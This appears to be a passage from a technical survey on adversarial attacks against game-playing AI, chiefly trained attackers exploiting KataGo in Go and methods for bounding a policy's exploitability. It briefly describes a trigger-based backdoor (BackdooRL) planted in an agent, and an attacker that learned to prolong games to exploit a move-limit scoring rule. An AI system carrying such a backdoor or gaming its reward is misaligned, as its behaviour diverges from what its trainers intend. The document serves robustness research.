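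### How much search the ring exploit survives

The finished ring attacker always made 600 visits per move, whatever its victim did.

| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. To finish these games, Wang and colleagues split the search across 1,024 parallel threads, which makes KataGo somewhat weaker than it would be with the same number of visits in a single thread. With only 50 games, the true win rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%.

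Against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits, the attacker scored 0.95 out of a possible 1, so a best response could score at most 0.05 more, even though nobody knows what it is. At a million visits, the attacker lost nine of its 50 games, which leaves more room for improvement. In five of those losses, a Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team found a position where the attacker had already trapped the ring and could have forced a win, but made a mistake that let KataGo escape.

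The attacker had predicted KataGo's replies without simulating its search. When Wang and colleagues let the attacker simulate that search, it found the winning move in all five positions. One position took 100,000 simulated visits, but two took only ten. If the attacker had won all five games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%. The same network therefore appears to play better against KataGo when it has a more accurate model of KataGo. The experiment replayed only selected positions, though, so we don't know how much the win rate would rise over new games.

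More search prevents some of the victim's losing moves, but not all. Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games against an earlier attacker where KataGo had made the losing move after 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. The attacker then learned to set traps that took more moves to complete. The decisive mistake came about six moves before the capture on average in games against an earlier, less heavily trained attacker, and about eight moves before it in games that the finished attacker won against KataGo with 10 million visits. In five positions from games where KataGo used a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

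### Losing to beginners

A novice on Wang and colleagues' team easily beat the passing attacker and beat the ring attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The ring attacker played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In those games it predicted its opponents' moves with KataGo's network, which is a poor model of a beginner. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have made much difference.

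The attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against. Winning any games is remarkable for such a weak player. But these win rates are almost useless as a measure of how exploitable the programs are, because a copy of either program would win half its games against the original.

People can also use the exploit, and more flexibly than the trained attacker. After studying the attacker's games, the team's Go expert won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot on the server without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. With that handicap, a human professional would beat practically anyone.

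### Retraining KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attacker was setting up a ring. By May 2023, the attacker won 6% of games when the new network played without search, and none of 50 when it used 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped for a conference deadline.

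The extra training lowered the attacker's win rate against its original victim, the unpatched 2022 network, from 97% to 56%.

Tseng and colleagues repeated the attack on later networks. Further training raised an attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computation used for the defence. They do not give the number of visits for this result, although the table of their attackers' results shows that the number of visits makes a large difference.

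| KataGo network | Visits | Attacker | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 512 | "Gift" attacker | 91% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring attacker trained on networks up to December 2023 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | Ring attacker trained on networks up to December 2023 | 27% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | Ring attacker trained on the May 2024 network | 35% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | Ring attacker trained on the May 2024 network | 75% |
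| May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring attacker trained on the May 2024 network | 56% |

At 65,536 visits, the attacker trained on the May 2024 network did better against the December 2023 network than the attacker trained on networks up to that date, and it used much less additional training (293 GPU-days compared with 1,098). The attacker that scored 27% was therefore not a best response, and its long training run had not brought it close to one. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this attacker had by chance found an unusually narrow version of the ring, which small changes couldn't improve. A copy of the December 2023 network would have scored higher than both attackers.

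The "gift" attacker learned an entirely different exploit because its training started from an earlier checkpoint. The other attackers in the table continued from a finished ring attacker, but Tseng and colleagues started this one from the version saved at 227 million training steps, before the ring exploit had become dominant. It learned to set up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. The exploit works much less well when KataGo searches more.

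Training games that had not finished by move 900 were stopped and scored on the board at that point. This attacker began to prolong games with repeated captures until 59% of them reached the limit, and without a change to the scoring it might have learned to lead at move 900 rather than to win at Go. Counting such games as losses reduced the share to 22%, and an even larger penalty reduced it to zero.

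KataGo's developer added positions from both new exploits to its training in February 2024. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the ring attacker that had won 65% of games at 4,096 visits won 3%. An attacker trained against the May network then found another version of the ring, which was larger and oblong.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

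Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training KataGo and training its attacker. In each round, the victim, KataGo, first learned to beat the latest attacker, playing 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of that attacker and the rest against itself. They then froze the victim and continued training the previous round's attacker against it. With 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training on.

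| Round | Attacker's training (GPU-days) | Most visits the victim used in that training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 1,005 | 512 |

Attackers 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against their own victims when those victims used 16 or more visits. If the contest had ended after round 8, the defence would have seemed to be winning. Attacker 9 then beat all the victims, including 5, 6 and 8, even when they used 4,096 visits. Those three victims had therefore been exploitable all along, and their own attackers had missed it.

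Tseng and colleagues think the three attackers got stuck in local minima, each refining the first version of the ring that worked a little. They consider it equally plausible that the victims had become harder to learn against, so a successful attack took more training to find. Attackers 6 and 8 are weak evidence for local minima because their training was short. Attacker 5 is stronger evidence, since it trained for almost as long as attacker 9 and never got past 32 visits. But attacker 9 benefited from every earlier round, and its ancestors' training totals more than 6,000 GPU-days.

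The choice of training opponents can also stall an attacker, as happened in round 4. The attacker trained first against an early version of victim 4. When it moved to the finished victim with 64 visits, its win rate was 3% and didn't seem to be improving. More training against the early version raised the rate only to 5%. When Tseng and colleagues instead started the attacker against the finished victim with 4 visits, it progressed to 256 visits. They estimate that the detour through the early version wasted 420 GPU-days.

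### The attackers that stopped improving

Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers against victim 9 without letting them practise on the earlier victims. One started from the version saved before the ring exploit became dominant, and the other from the finished 2022 ring attacker. The table compares them with other players that faced the same victim. The trained attackers all used 600 visits per move.

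| Player | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker from the early version | 81% | 4% | – |
| Attacker from the finished ring attacker | 91% | 5% | – |
| Attacker 9 | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo's 2022 network, with as many visits as the victim | – | 66% | – |
| Copy of victim 9, with as many visits as the victim | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both separately trained attackers learned new versions of the ring that worked well at 512 visits, but they then stopped improving, with win rates of 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits. Attacker 9's 59% win rate shows that victim 9 still had a serious weakness when it searched properly, although the flat curves alone could suggest otherwise.

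Attacker 9 also fails the test. The 2022 KataGo network, an ancestor of the victim that plays ordinary Go, won 66% of games against the victim at 4,096 visits. That is a score of 0.32 points, compared with 0.18 for attacker 9, so attacker 9 recovered at most 56% of the victim's exploitability. At 65,536 visits, a copy of the victim would have done better than attacker 9.

The definition of a best response sets no limit on computation, so attacker 9 still falls short of one even though it made only 600 visits per move and the 2022 network made 4,096. A limit could make sense if the question is what an opponent can do with little computation. One measure of robustness defined by Tseng and colleagues limits the attacker to no more computation per move than the victim. The 2022 network is the same size as victim 9, so it roughly meets that limit.

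The ordinary network's win also shows that learning to resist familiar rings made Victim 9 weaker at normal Go. A search for exotic exploits measured only part of the strength it had lost.

Training curves were a poor guide to which attackers would eventually succeed. The original ring attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then improved abruptly. One of the separately trained attackers improved steadily and then stalled, and Tseng and colleagues say its curve was consistent with either a permanent plateau or a pause before a similar jump. Starting from a strong network did not guarantee progress either. When they started an attacker from the 2022 KataGo network, its win rate against that network stayed flat for 50 million steps, by which time other attackers had clearly improved.

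A new network design didn't remove the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program that uses a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, but a ring attacker with further training won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

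### Attacks on other game-playing systems

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) attacks chess models that generate one move after another, much as a language model generates words. The attacker tries to provoke an illegal move, not to win. One attack chooses the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. Another chooses the move that most distorts the board position encoded inside the network. A third, from earlier work, plays the moves to which the model gives the lowest probability.

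These attacks follow fixed rules and need no training, so they are easy to use as rivals in the better-known-policy test. But each rule scores only the next move. The attacker trained against KataGo needed more than 100 moves to build and close its trap, and a one-move rule would find such a plan only if every move happened to score well on its own.

In games that aren't zero-sum, an attacker can lower the victim's score without raising its own. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested attacks on fixed policies in a coin-collecting game. An attacker trained only to reduce the victim's reward collected no coins, and every victim scored zero, so the scores couldn't be used to tell good victims from bad ones. The paper's alternative method restricts the attacker to rational play, and it exposed real weaknesses without such sabotage.

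Another approach is to change the situation instead of training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for a varied set of situations in which the victim plays badly. It is faster than the attacks on KataGo and AlphaZero and works with any kind of program. But a loss from such a situation gives a lower bound on exploitability in the normal game only if an opponent can bring the situation about. Wang and colleagues make a similar objection to an attack on KataGo that added two stones to the board. The altered game record implied that KataGo had just chosen a bad move, and an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could win by making it resign.

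## Judging an attacker that fails to win

When a trained attacker fails to beat a victim, either the victim has no serious weakness or the attacker has missed it. Nobody can be certain which without an exact answer, but four checks can expose a poor attacker:

1. Compare its score with the game value and with the score of the policy that normally plays its side.
2. Plant a weakness in a copy of the victim and see whether the same training finds it.
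3. Train for longer and see whether the score rises.
4. Try other methods, starting points and seeds, and see whether they reach the same score.

### The score of the victim's usual opponent

A best response scores at least the game value. It also scores at least as much as the policy that played the other side during the victim's training, since that policy is one possible response. If $\pi_1$ is the usual opponent of the victim $\pi_2$, a best response to $\pi_2$ scores at least

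$$\max\big(v_1^*,\;u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)\big)$$

The game value $v_1^*$ is usually unknown in large games, but you can measure the other term by having the two policies play each other. If the attacker scores less than the usual opponent, the usual opponent's score is the better lower bound.

Holeček and Lisý built this check into their 2026 protocol for testing NashDreamer, their method for learning with a world model. They trained ten PPO attackers for each seat, giving each attacker 3,000 updates, a tenth of the training that the longest-trained victims had received. They flagged any result where the best attackers from the two seats scored less in total than the frozen policies scored against each other. They took a flag to mean that the attackers' budget was too small, not that the victim was unexploitable.

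None of the main results needed a mark. When Holeček and Lisý averaged the ten attackers instead of taking the best, only the result for NashDreamer's final Goofspiel policies needed one, because the average attacker fell short against two of the ten victims.

Applying the check to each seat separately is safer. If one attacker beats the usual opponent's score by 0.2 and the attacker in the other seat falls short by 0.1, the total is still positive and doesn't reveal the shortfall. Replacing the weaker attacker with the usual opponent would raise the bound from 0.1 to 0.2.

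### A weakness planted on purpose

*PolicyCleanse* (2022) describes an attack called BackdooRL, which sabotages an agent during training. The agent plays normally until its opponent makes a particular sequence of moves, the trigger, and then it fails. An experimenter can plant a similar weakness in a copy of the victim without retraining it, by adding a few lines of code that make it resign after the trigger. A best response to this copy is then known, even in a game as large as Go, because an attacker that plays the trigger wins every time.

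The longer the trigger, the harder it is to find. Suppose the attacker has four options per move, must play the trigger as its opening moves, and plays 100,000 games choosing moves at random.

| Moves in the trigger | Possible sequences | Chance of finding the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4,096 | Almost 100% |
| 8 | 65,536 | 78% |
| 9 | 262,144 | 32% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 9% |

If the attacker finds six-move triggers but not ten-move ones, its failure against the original victim is only weak evidence against weaknesses that take ten exact moves to reach. *PolicyCleanse* points out that the search is much larger when the trigger consists of continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, and its length is unknown.

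Failing to find the trigger is stronger evidence about an attacker's ability than finding it. Exploiting a resignation trigger takes no skill once the attacker knows the moves, whereas the ring exploit in Go takes more than a hundred moves of good play. It helps to plant several kinds of weakness, including some that the attacker can exploit only by playing well after finding them.

### More training

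If doubling the training raises the score, the earlier attacker was not a best response. If it doesn't, the attacker may still be stuck, as the Go attackers were for long stretches before they improved. The extra training should also include more exploration, because an attacker that has already cut its random moves to a minimum will mostly refine its current strategy.

Holeček and Lisý argue that 3,000 updates are enough because finding a best response is much easier than finding an equilibrium. But giving attackers the same number of updates against every victim doesn't ensure that they fall equally short of a best response. Suppose two victims both have an exploitability of 0.5, and the attackers reach 0.4 against the first and 0.2 against the second. The second victim is only harder to learn against, but it would look half as exploitable as the first.

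### Other methods and starting points

*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), a paper on games with up to thousands of agents, froze all but one agent and trained three policies for the remaining one. One used REINFORCE, one used PPO, and one looked a single step ahead using learned value estimates. Each started from a different policy and trained for 50,000 games. The paper reports the highest score as a lower bound.

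If the methods' scores differ by more than sampling error, the lower ones don't come from best responses. Agreement is less informative because the methods may all miss the same weakness. In *Mean-Field Diffuser*, for example, all three policies had the same number of training games, so they could all miss a weakness that takes longer to find. Varying the method or starting point is worthwhile because it exposed weaknesses in Slumbot and KataGo that long training runs had missed.

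### How many games and how many runs

Suppose an attacker wins none of 1,000 test games. If its true win rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 0.003. We can therefore be 95% confident that this attacker wins less than 0.3% of its games. This doesn't limit how often the best attacker could win. In the lock game, an attacker that always starts with the wrong move would lose a million test games in a row, even though a best response wins every game.

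New training runs are more useful than extra test games. If each run has a chance $q$ of finding an exploit, the chance that $n$ independent runs all fail to find one is $(1-q)^n$.

| Chance that one run finds the exploit | Chance that ten runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

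Ten failed runs rule out only success rates above about 26% per run, at 95% confidence. The success rate also depends on the method and the length of the runs. For example, if a method needs at least 200 million steps to find the exploit, a hundred runs of 100 million steps will all fail.

The spread between seeds gives a rough idea of whether more runs would help. The table shows Holeček and Lisý's estimates of NashConv for the final policies. RNaD (regularised Nash dynamics) is a policy-gradient method that penalises moving away from a reference policy. NashDreamer can train its policies with either RNaD or magnetic mirror descent.

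| Game and victim's training method | Best of ten attackers | Average attacker | Average as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, magnetic mirror descent | 0.732 | 0.684 | 93% |
| Goofspiel, RNaD | 0.356 | 0.279 | 78% |
| Goofspiel, NashDreamer with RNaD | 0.168 | 0.093 | 55% |
| Battleship, magnetic mirror descent | 1.022 | 0.831 | 81% |
| Battleship, NashDreamer with magnetic mirror descent | 0.817 | 0.612 | 75% |

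Each attacker played 100,000 test games, so these gaps are too large to be sampling error. Against the Goofspiel victims that look strongest, a typical attacker found only about half as much exploitability as the best of ten, and training more attackers might well have revealed more. Against the weakest Goofspiel victims in the table, the random seed made little difference.

The highest of several measured scores is partly luck, so it tends to be too high. Choosing among saved versions of an attacker adds to this bias. Testing one attacker every 5,000 steps for a million steps, with 1,000 games per test, gives 200 win rates. The highest would average about 54.3% even if the attacker's true win rate stayed at 50%, so the reported score should come only from new games that weren't used to choose the version.

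### Exploitability and the difficulty of exploiting

Two victims with nearly the same exploitability can take very different amounts of work to exploit. Timbers and colleagues compared two such victims in Leduc poker, a player that always folds and a CFR+ policy. An attacker can take the ante from the player that always folds by not folding first. The CFR+ policy's play depends on its cards and the betting, so an attacker has to learn in which situations it makes mistakes.

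In the 2020 version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues proposed measuring a victim's strength by how much training an attacker needs. Unlike exploitability, this measure would distinguish a strong chess program with one losing line from a program that always resigns.

Which measure matters more depends on who might attack. The difficulty of finding a weakness matters if each opponent has to find it alone and has little time. It matters much less once someone has published the exploit, as happened with KataGo, where a human expert learned it from a trained attacker's games. Difficulty also depends on the attacker's method and starting point as well as on the victim, so a useful report would give the attacker's score at several training budgets and describe the method.

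### The Liar's Poker agent

Dewey and colleagues trained attackers against successive versions of Solly in a three-player game, with one attacker facing two frozen copies of Solly. A player who makes a successful bid wins 1 from each opponent, so an attacker can average at most 2 per round. The attackers averaged about 1.0 against a version of Solly saved after 10,000 training steps and about 0.25 against much later versions.

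The three-player game has no game value in the two-player sense, but the attackers can still be compared with the usual opponent. When three copies of Solly play each other, their scores add up to zero, so a copy averages zero over the three positions, well below the attackers' 0.25. Dewey and colleagues averaged ten tests of 1,000 rounds for each position, which makes the standard error at most 0.02. The mature Solly is therefore exploitable. This wasn't apparent from ordinary play, since Solly averaged 0.17 per hand against pairs of elite human players, with a standard error of 0.15.

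Dewey and colleagues take the fall from 1.0 to 0.25 as evidence that Solly became less exploitable. But the attackers' training budget stayed the same while Solly improved, so Solly may also have become harder to learn against. The high score against the early version shows that the training method works on an easy victim, but not that it would find a subtle weakness. The test with a larger network doesn't show whether a million steps were enough.

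Someone could test the two explanations by training attackers against the mature Solly for longer, or by starting them from attackers that beat earlier versions. If the new attackers' average stayed near 0.25, Dewey and colleagues' interpretation would be more convincing. The smallest two-player version has only 18 possible bids and ten distinct hands per player, so an exact calculation might be possible there.

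### Exact certificates

Even an attacker that passes every check gives only a lower bound. To show that a victim is robust, you need an upper bound, a score that no attacker can exceed.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* calculates exploitability exactly in Leduc, a five-rank version of Leduc, and Liar's Dice. Whenever its agent considers a new strategy, it computes a best response to the complete strategy over the whole game tree. The agent uses the strategy only if its exploitability $B$ is within a set limit. Its expected score is then at least the game value minus $B$ per hand against any opponent, even one that knows the strategy.

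This guarantee requires a game small enough to solve for the best response exactly, and an agent that plays the certified strategy unchanged. Small changes in how a strategy is constructed can greatly affect its exploitability. In one comparison of two strategies that used the same model of the opponent, the certified strategy had an exploitability of 0.15. The other, which mixed an equilibrium with a full best response to the model, had an exploitability of 2.04.

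A program can sometimes certify a bound on the best-response score without exploring the whole game tree. Suppose an attacker can score between −1 and 1, and the program has explored only part of the tree. It can calculate the best response twice, first assuming that the attacker scores −1 in every unexplored branch and then assuming that it scores 1. The true best-response score lies between the two results. If chance and the victim's policy prevent any attacker from reaching unexplored branches in more than 2% of games, the two results differ by at most 0.04.

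*Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (2020) shows that the time needed to check a certificate of this type depends on the certificate's size, not the game's. But some games have no small certificate, and even finding one close to the smallest possible size is NP-hard. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) extends the approach to games that a program can access only by playing them in a simulator. In the paper's experiments, exploring a small fraction of the game tree gave useful guarantees.

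These methods search for strategies that come with a certificate, whereas someone testing a program like KataGo has to take the program as it is. In Go, an attacker can often steer every game into an unexplored branch. The upper bound is then a certain win for the attacker, which rules nothing out. Naboulsi says a certified upper bound for the largest takeover auction is still an open problem and suggests local best response as a possible way to get one. As used in poker, though, that method gives only another lower bound.

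### Continuity bounds

Another idea is to show that the victim is close to an equilibrium policy and therefore can't be very exploitable. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, studied policies that learn by imitating an equilibrium. Let $\epsilon$ be the imitation error, meaning the total difference in action probabilities, averaged over the states that the equilibrium players visit. For $n$ players and a discount factor $\gamma$, the most any player can gain by deviating is at most

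$$\frac{2n\epsilon+\delta(\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\delta(\epsilon)$ is a limit on how far a best response can move when the opponents' policies change by $\epsilon$, measured in the same way. It ranges from 0 to 2, and the bound can be used only if $\delta(\epsilon)$ is known in advance.

With two players, a discount factor of 0.99 and an imitation error of 0.001, the bound is 40 if best responses don't move at all. The largest possible gain is 200, so this rules out most of the range. If best responses can move as far as possible, the bound is 20,040, which rules out nothing. Bergerault and colleagues proved that without further assumptions about the game, 2 is the only safe value for $\delta(\epsilon)$, however small the error. The bound works best when each player has one policy that is optimal whatever the others do, which is rarely true of interesting games.

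The bound can be very loose even in a simple game. Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors choose rock 34% of the time and the other actions 33% each. Any policy is a best response to the equilibrium policy, but the only best response to this one is to always play paper, which is a distance of 4/3 from the equilibrium policy. With no discounting in a single round, the bound is about 1.39, but always playing paper gains only 0.01.

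The more serious problem is that $\epsilon$ is an average over states that the equilibrium players visit. A policy can match an equilibrium in all those states and still play terribly elsewhere, and an attacker can deliberately steer the game into the other states. A limit on the error in every information state would be much stronger. If scores lie between −1 and 1, the victim makes at most $T$ moves per game, and its action probabilities differ from an equilibrium policy's by at most $\epsilon$ in total at each information state, then its exploitability is at most $T\epsilon$. With 50 moves and an error of 0.001, this bound is 0.05. But checking the error in every information state requires an equilibrium policy for comparison and a way to cover all those states, neither of which is available in Go.

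### A provable defence

In *PATROL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed a training method that they describe as the first provable defence against trained attackers. It keeps several policies for each player and repeatedly trains each one with PPO against the strongest opponent in the other player's population. Their theorem guarantees that the method converges to an approximate equilibrium, where no attacker could do much better than the victim's own training partner, but it doesn't guarantee any particular win rate.

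The proof assumes a smooth value function, a learning rate within certain limits, and populations large enough to contain an exact best response. The last assumption takes for granted what attackers are trained to find. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if both populations contain only rock and paper, nothing in them beats paper, even though scissors always does. Further training would soon find scissors in such a small game, but it might not find the best response in a complex one. Guo and colleagues used two policies per player in their main experiments.

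They also trained attackers against the finished victims in simulated robot games, Pong and StarCraft II. On average, these attackers won less often than the victim's own training partner in every game. By the first check above, the average attacker therefore wasn't a best response, because copying the training partner would have worked better. Guo and colleagues instead take the result as confirmation of their guarantee. When the victims were trained by ordinary self-play, the same attacks did better than the victims' training partners. So the new method made its victims harder to exploit with those attacks, but the experiments don't establish how exploitable they are. Guo and colleagues add that their guarantee doesn't hold for turn-based games, which excludes chess, Go and poker.
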